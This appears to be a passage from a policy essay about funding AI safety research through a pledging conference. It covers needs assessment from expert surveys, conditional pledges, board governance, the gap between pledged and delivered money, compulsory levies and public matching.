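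*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends AI funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. It also proposes a joint emergency response consisting of agreed steps, such as halting a model's deployment, but does not specify who would pay investigators.

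### Two lists without prices

AI safety researchers have already done part of a needs assessment by listing what they think matters. The first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) combined the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with about a dozen existing research agendas. A committee of eight wrote the draft, more than 100 people from 11 countries commented on it, and the writers kept the points on which most participants agreed.

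This method produces a list that many researchers can accept, which is probably why the list is unranked. People who have just agreed on a text are unlikely to reopen it to rank each other's subjects.

The 2026 edition is more useful to a funder because it also groups the priorities by problem, such as cyber misuse, biological security and child safety. Its contributors think the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A needs assessment should therefore separate problems that need more research from problems that need companies to act, because a research grant will do little for the second kind.

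*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, ranked 105 areas of technical safety research. It invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, but only 53 did so. These respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10bn of damage. The second was that an extra $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores on the two statements.

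| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10m | Product | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Access controls and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

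The exact ranking means little. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting, and if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have fallen from first place to third. People also rated their own fields, and 29 areas got too few answers to rank. The broad pattern is more believable, because six of the top ten areas involve testing for dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed least about areas of this kind.

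The survey does not show what the work would cost, because experts were asked only whether $10m would help in each area. Thirteen of the 15 highest-ranked areas scored at least 4 on both statements, but this does not justify asking funders for $130m ($10m for each). The experts thought $10m would not help enough in eight important areas, mostly in security. Those areas may need the most money, and a funder who went down the ranking would reach them last.

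### Pledges for using AI

Governments and companies have held pledging events for AI, but to spread its use rather than to make it safer.

In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3bn fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. According to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026), he defended the figure by saying it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The comparison shows the sum is affordable, but not that it is the right amount.

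His staff had described the needs in more detail the year before in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five levels of AI maturity and explains what each would need to reach the next. A country at the lowest level needs basic computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models, which private investors are unlikely to pay for. An AI safety assessment could sort research in the same way, since an untested idea, a promising method and a tool ready for use need different amounts of money from different funders. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the fund, counts the submission of the 2025 report as a completed milestone, but donors would also want to know how much money had arrived.

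The European Commission's scheme, Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), asks companies and foundations to give researchers models, computing, data, software licences or training. The Brussels Times lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to pledge, but gives no total. Donors must show "sustained support" for science beyond their direct commercial interests. The Commission will review the pledges and the progress on them at an annual summit, which is more scrutiny than Pakistan's donors faced.

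The White House announced the largest sum on 8 October 2026, $2.4bn in AI tools and computing credits for American science. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1bn and $500m, together more than 60% of the total. Other contributors included OpenAI, with $200m, and Anthropic and Google, with $150m each. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* points out that nobody has explained how the companies will set this capacity aside when paying customers want it too. An organiser who accepts credits should ask for delivery dates.

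These events suggest that companies will pledge a lot when a government asks, when the gift consists of their own products, and when the recipients may become customers. Companies would get no such commercial benefit from giving cash to investigate their own failures, so the $2.4bn is a poor guide to what an AI safety conference could raise.

### Who should assess the need

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international cooperation, says a shared assessment could come from the UN's scientific panel on AI or from the International AI Safety Report, which governments' AI safety institutes could jointly continue as a yearly or six-monthly publication. Some researchers want the UN panel to cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, so that more countries stay involved. That may be good diplomacy, but it would make the panel slow and poorly suited to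 writing a list of safety work with cost estimates. The institutes are a better choice because their staff test models, though some also run research programmes and might apply for the funding.

The institutes could convene experts to rate the items listed in the Singapore Consensus. A separate group of cost analysts, who would be paid a fixed fee and would not apply for grants, could then estimate the cost of the highest-rated items, using figures from research groups and checking them against past grants.

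The institutes could collect the ratings with the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk, see the group's answers and reasons, and then rate again. MIT Sloan describes a study that used this method to assess AI risks from 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one of them business as usual. Rating each risk with and without extra work would help a funder more than a single score, because a severe risk that companies are already reducing may not need a grant.

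The institutes would also have to recruit more experts. O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 ratings, about five for each area. Collecting ten for each of the 105 areas would require 1,050 ratings. Merging the areas into 50 broader ones would reduce that to 500, which is manageable, especially if the organisers pay the experts. The organisers should publish the spread of scores as well as the average, since an area that half the experts rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average as one that everybody rates 3, but is a very different prospect for funders.

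### Costing research without a caseload

Assessors can estimate what competent people could usefully do in alignment research over the next two years and add up the cost of their salaries, computing and buildings. They can't calculate the total need as a humanitarian planner can, by multiplying the number of hungry people by the price of food, because nobody knows what it would cost to solve alignment.

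The invented example below comes to $220m over two years.

| Item | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 research teams | $2m each per year | $60m |
| 20 pilot projects and their follow-ups | $1m per pilot and $8m per follow-up | $60m |
| Secure testing facility | Builder's quotation and running costs | $30m |
| Incident team | 20 people at $500,000 each per year | $20m |
| Incident reserve | 20 small investigations, one large one and advances to victims | $50m |

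The pilots are the hardest item to price because most of them will lead nowhere. If *n* pilots cost *a* each, and a share *p* of them earn a follow-up costing *b*, the expected cost is

*n* × (*a* + *p* × *b*).

If a quarter of 20 pilots continue, the total cost is 20 × ($1m + 0.25 × $8m), or $60m. It falls to $36m if only a tenth continue and rises to $100m if half do. The assessors should publish this range, and the fund should release the follow-up money only after outsiders have reviewed the pilots. Donors would then not have to trust a precise estimate of what a discovery will cost.

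Assessors also need to check how many research teams are ready to start. The rejected finalists of the Alignment Project are an obvious place to look. If assessors find only ten teams, the request for research teams should be $40m, even if 15 teams would be better for the world. Asking for more could leave the organisers in the same position as Pakistan's government, with pledges but nothing ready to spend them on.

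The assessors should also subtract work that a funder has already promised to pay for. Some of the 15 teams might have grants for next year, and including their full budgets would overstate the gap.

### Separate money for research and response

In this example, research costs $150m and incident response costs $70m. Each should have its own account, or "window", so that research spending cannot use up the incident reserve. The board should aim to commit all the money in the research window, but it should count it as a success if the response window stays full because there were few incidents that year.

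The board could move money from response to research only when the reserve was above an agreed minimum, such as $25m. If the reserve fell below that, members would top it up within 30 days in proportions they had already accepted. A duty officer could approve small response payments. Research funding would be replenished every two years, with a new needs assessment each time.

Donors could choose which funding window to support, so a company could pay for incident response without endorsing the research agenda. Letting donors choose a single project would recreate CGIAR's problem.

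### Making pledges conditional

The $30m testing facility would be useless half built, so it suits conditional pledges. Suppose five funders each promise $6m on condition that the pledges reach $30m. But if each independently has a 90% chance of paying, the chance that all five pay is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is a poor basis for signing a building contract.

A sixth pledge of $6m helps a great deal. The facility still needs only five payments, and the chance of getting at least five out of six is

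0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 89%.

If all six pay, the fund can return $1m to each. This calculation assumes that one funder's failure to pay doesn't make another's more likely, which is too optimistic if several are AI companies and their share prices fall together. It would be safer still to collect the money before the contract is signed and refund it if the total falls short.

Companies could also make their pledges depend on one another. For example, each of five companies could offer $5m on the condition that at least three of the others do the same. The secretariat could collect these offers in private and find the largest group whose conditions are all met. If all five make the offer, they all pay. If one refuses, the other four still pay, because each has three others. If two refuse, each of the remaining three has only two others, so nobody pays. Lowering the condition to two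 others would mean those three still pay, but it would also make it easier for two companies to stay out and benefit for free.

Conditions are less useful for divisible work such as the research teams, where an unconditional lead gift would do better.

### Recording payments and limiting votes

Each funder would state its pledge on a written form, with payment dates, any restrictions and its previous year's spending on the same kind of work. The fund would publish the forms and update them every quarter, so anyone could check whether a pledge had increased a funder's total spending. For example, a funder that spent $20m on outside safety research last year, pledges $15m and then spends only $5m elsewhere has not increased its total.

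The record should count credits when researchers use them. If a company offers $10m in credits and researchers use $3m before the rest expire, the company has contributed $3m at list price. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend regular public assessments of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments on AI. Similar assessments should cover companies and foundations.

Funders might hold four seats on a board of nine, with AI companies holding no more than two of those. The other five would go to people who neither give to the fund nor receive from it. Company members would leave the room for decisions about their own or a competitor's models. The number of seats a funder held would not depend on how much it gave. Large donors may dislike this, but the United States accepted a single seat on the Global Fund's board.

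Limiting a funder's votes does not limit its control over the money it earmarks. A funder that holds one seat but earmarks half the budget has more power than the other eight members together. The organisers could cap the total earmarked for each item at its listed cost, and require that a share of each gift be left for the board to allocate.

### What a 64% headline might be worth

Suppose funders at the conference pledge $50m in unrestricted cash, $50m in earmarked cash and $40m in credits. The organisers would announce a total of $140m, or 64% of the $220m need. That would be a very good result by the standards of UN appeals, but the funders would not yet have delivered any of the cash or credits.

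Now suppose that $30m of the cash is relabelled from the funders' existing safety budgets, and that they pay 80% of the rest.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|
| All pledges | $140m | 64% |
| Cash pledges | $100m | 45% |
| Cash pledges that are new | $70m | 32% |
| New cash received | $56m | 25% |

The relabelled $30m may well arrive and pay for items on the list, but other work in the field would lose the same amount. The assumed 80% payment rate is also optimistic for a first conference. If donors paid 43% of the new pledges, as Pakistan's donors did, the new cash would be about $30m, or 14% of the need.

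The credits would help only with computing. If computing makes up $25m of the $220m, at least $15m of the credits meet no need on the list. Even if researchers can use the full $25m, the new cash and useful credits come to $81m, or 37% of the $220m.

The board would then have to choose what to fund. If it paid for the incident team ($20m) and a small reserve ($10m), it would have $26m of new cash left. That would not be enough to build the testing facility, but it would pay for six research teams for two years and leave $2m for two pilots. This would be a worthwhile result, though some people would call it a failure because the organisers announced 64%.

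Earmarks could make it worse. If all the relabelled money is in the earmarked half, the board can freely allocate $40m of the new cash. If it is all in the unearmarked half, the board can freely allocate only $16m, which does not cover the incident team.

### Would one list narrow the research?

Critics could reasonably worry that a common list would push everyone towards the same ideas. The Singapore Consensus includes what most contributors accept, so unusual ideas rarely make it in. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that framing their question around $10m and two years disadvantages long-term work, and theoretical research came near the bottom of their ranking. Their respondents also suggested 16 directions missing from a list of 105. If every funder had followed such a list ten years ago, some of today's most useful research might never have started.

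The $220m fund works out at $110m a year, about a fifth of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. Even if the whole sum came out of existing budgets, people outside the fund would still decide where the other four-fifths went. The fund could also let individual evaluators choose a few of the 20 pilots from outside the list without anyone else's agreement.

This doesn't fully answer the worry, because a list can influence people who never join the fund. A university may hire in the listed areas, and a cautious foundation may see them as safe choices. The danger is greatest for basic research, where nobody knows which approach will work. It is small for incident response and shared testing tools, where duplication wastes money and common standards help, so most of the first conference's list should cover those two areas.

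### Can companies pay for their own scrutiny?

AI companies have the most money and the most to lose from an embarrassing finding. They could give generously to research that makes their products more reliable and nothing to research that might show a product should not be on sale. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* calls for research into checking whether developers' safety claims are true. Governments need those checks, but the research is likely to miss out on company funding because companies may be reluctant to pay for checks they would have to undergo.

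The Health Effects Institute separates sponsors from studies, which removes most of the risk of sponsor influence once a study has begun. To keep companies from influencing which subjects are chosen, the assessors should finish the list of needs before companies pledge, and the fund should reserve money from governments and foundations for needs that companies avoid. If companies give $60m and governments and foundations give $40m, the $40m can cover those needs first.

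Without a common fund, safety work may still depend on AI companies. Under the accord that Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026, companies will work with outside auditors to assess their models, according to The Straits Times. An auditor hired by a company has more reason to please it than an investigator paid from a common account. Company money is therefore acceptable for testing and incident response if the company gives up control of the work. Companies should still not fund research on how governments should regulate AI, because even honest results would appear to be influenced by the funding.

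However, no voting rule can make a company give access to its models. The pledge form should cover access as well as money, with a named model and a date, and the record should show when a company fails to provide the access it pledged.

### One donor could pay for it all

Coefficient Giving could cover the $110m a year with roughly a ninth of its planned giving for 2026. If it agrees with the list, it can fund every item without a conference, a board or a secretariat. The other philanthropists may give too little to fund much of the list without it.

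Established groups can also raise money from several funders on their own. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured more than $30m in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It did so without a common account. A new incident team with no reputation would find this much harder, but a shared grant round could split its cost among philanthropists.

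The objection mostly succeeds if the conference would attract only philanthropists. A conference is worth holding only if it brings in governments and companies that can contribute something Coefficient cannot, either money that would not otherwise go to the field or access to models that no foundation can buy. Organisers could test this cheaply before booking a hall by publishing the list and asking for written offers from funders outside the current group. If those offers total less than, say, $30m, they should cancel the event and let existing donors use the list.

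Coefficient could also respond to a successful conference by spending less on the same work. If it withdrew 50 cents for every new dollar, the $56m in the example would add only $28m to the items on the list. The rest would go to whatever Coefficient funded instead. If that was other safety research, the field as a whole would still gain the full $56m, but the organisers would see only half of that gain in funding for their list.

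### A compulsory levy

A conference relies on companies to volunteer money, while a levy would require them to pay. In the free-rider example, each of five funders gained $0.30 from every dollar spent. If a law made each of them contribute $0.20 of every dollar, each would gain $0.10 overall, including those that would have refused to contribute voluntarily.

A $220m levy would be less than 0.1% of one large technology company's revenue if, as Guterres said, $3bn is less than 1% of it. A levy would also remove most of the gap between pledges and payments. Even if companies avoided a tenth of it, the fund would receive $198m, more than three times the new cash in the example.

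Some of the required payments would replace voluntary giving. A company that already gives $10m and then owes $10m may well stop its gifts, so most of the additional money would come from companies that now give nothing. Companies would also ask to deduct their own safety spending, which would bring back relabelling because they could use it to reduce what they owe. Lawmakers should refuse, or allow the deduction only for money that outsiders control.

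The larger obstacle is political. The September accord in the United States avoids mandatory rules, so an American levy looks unlikely for now. The EU or Britain could charge companies on their local sales, wherever they are based, but a country with a small market might worry about losing access to new models if it did this alone. Legislatures would also decide where the money went, and a finance ministry short of cash might keep some of it.

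A levy fits the response window better than the research window because companies' products cause the incidents, the cost of an incident team is fairly predictable, and nobody has to decide which scientific theory deserves support. In the example, the levy would need to raise $70m over two years, with the reserve topped up after each large incident.

### Public matching

A government could instead add public money to what private funders give. This needs no new tax on companies and limits what the government can lose if nobody else takes part.

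If the government matched every pledge in the example dollar for dollar, it would owe $140m, partly for relabelled budgets and unused credits. If it matched only new, unrestricted cash that had arrived, it would pay between $16m and $40m, depending on how much of the unrestricted cash was relabelled. New cash would then rise from $56m to between $72m and $96m, or 33% to 44% of the need. This rule would also give donors a reason to drop their earmarks, which few of the other rules do.

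A government willing to spend $40m might raise more by announcing the whole sum as a lead grant, which is simpler than matching other contributions. In the Munich opera experiment, a lead gift did better than a match. A finance minister may still find a match easier to defend.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest tax incentives for safety research, which, like a match, add public money to a company's own spending. With tax relief of 25%, a company that spends $10m bears $7.5m of the cost and taxpayers bear the rest. But the company chooses the project, so the public pays a quarter of the cost of research that the company might have done anyway. A match paid into the common fund at least lets the board decide how to spend both the company's contribution and the match.
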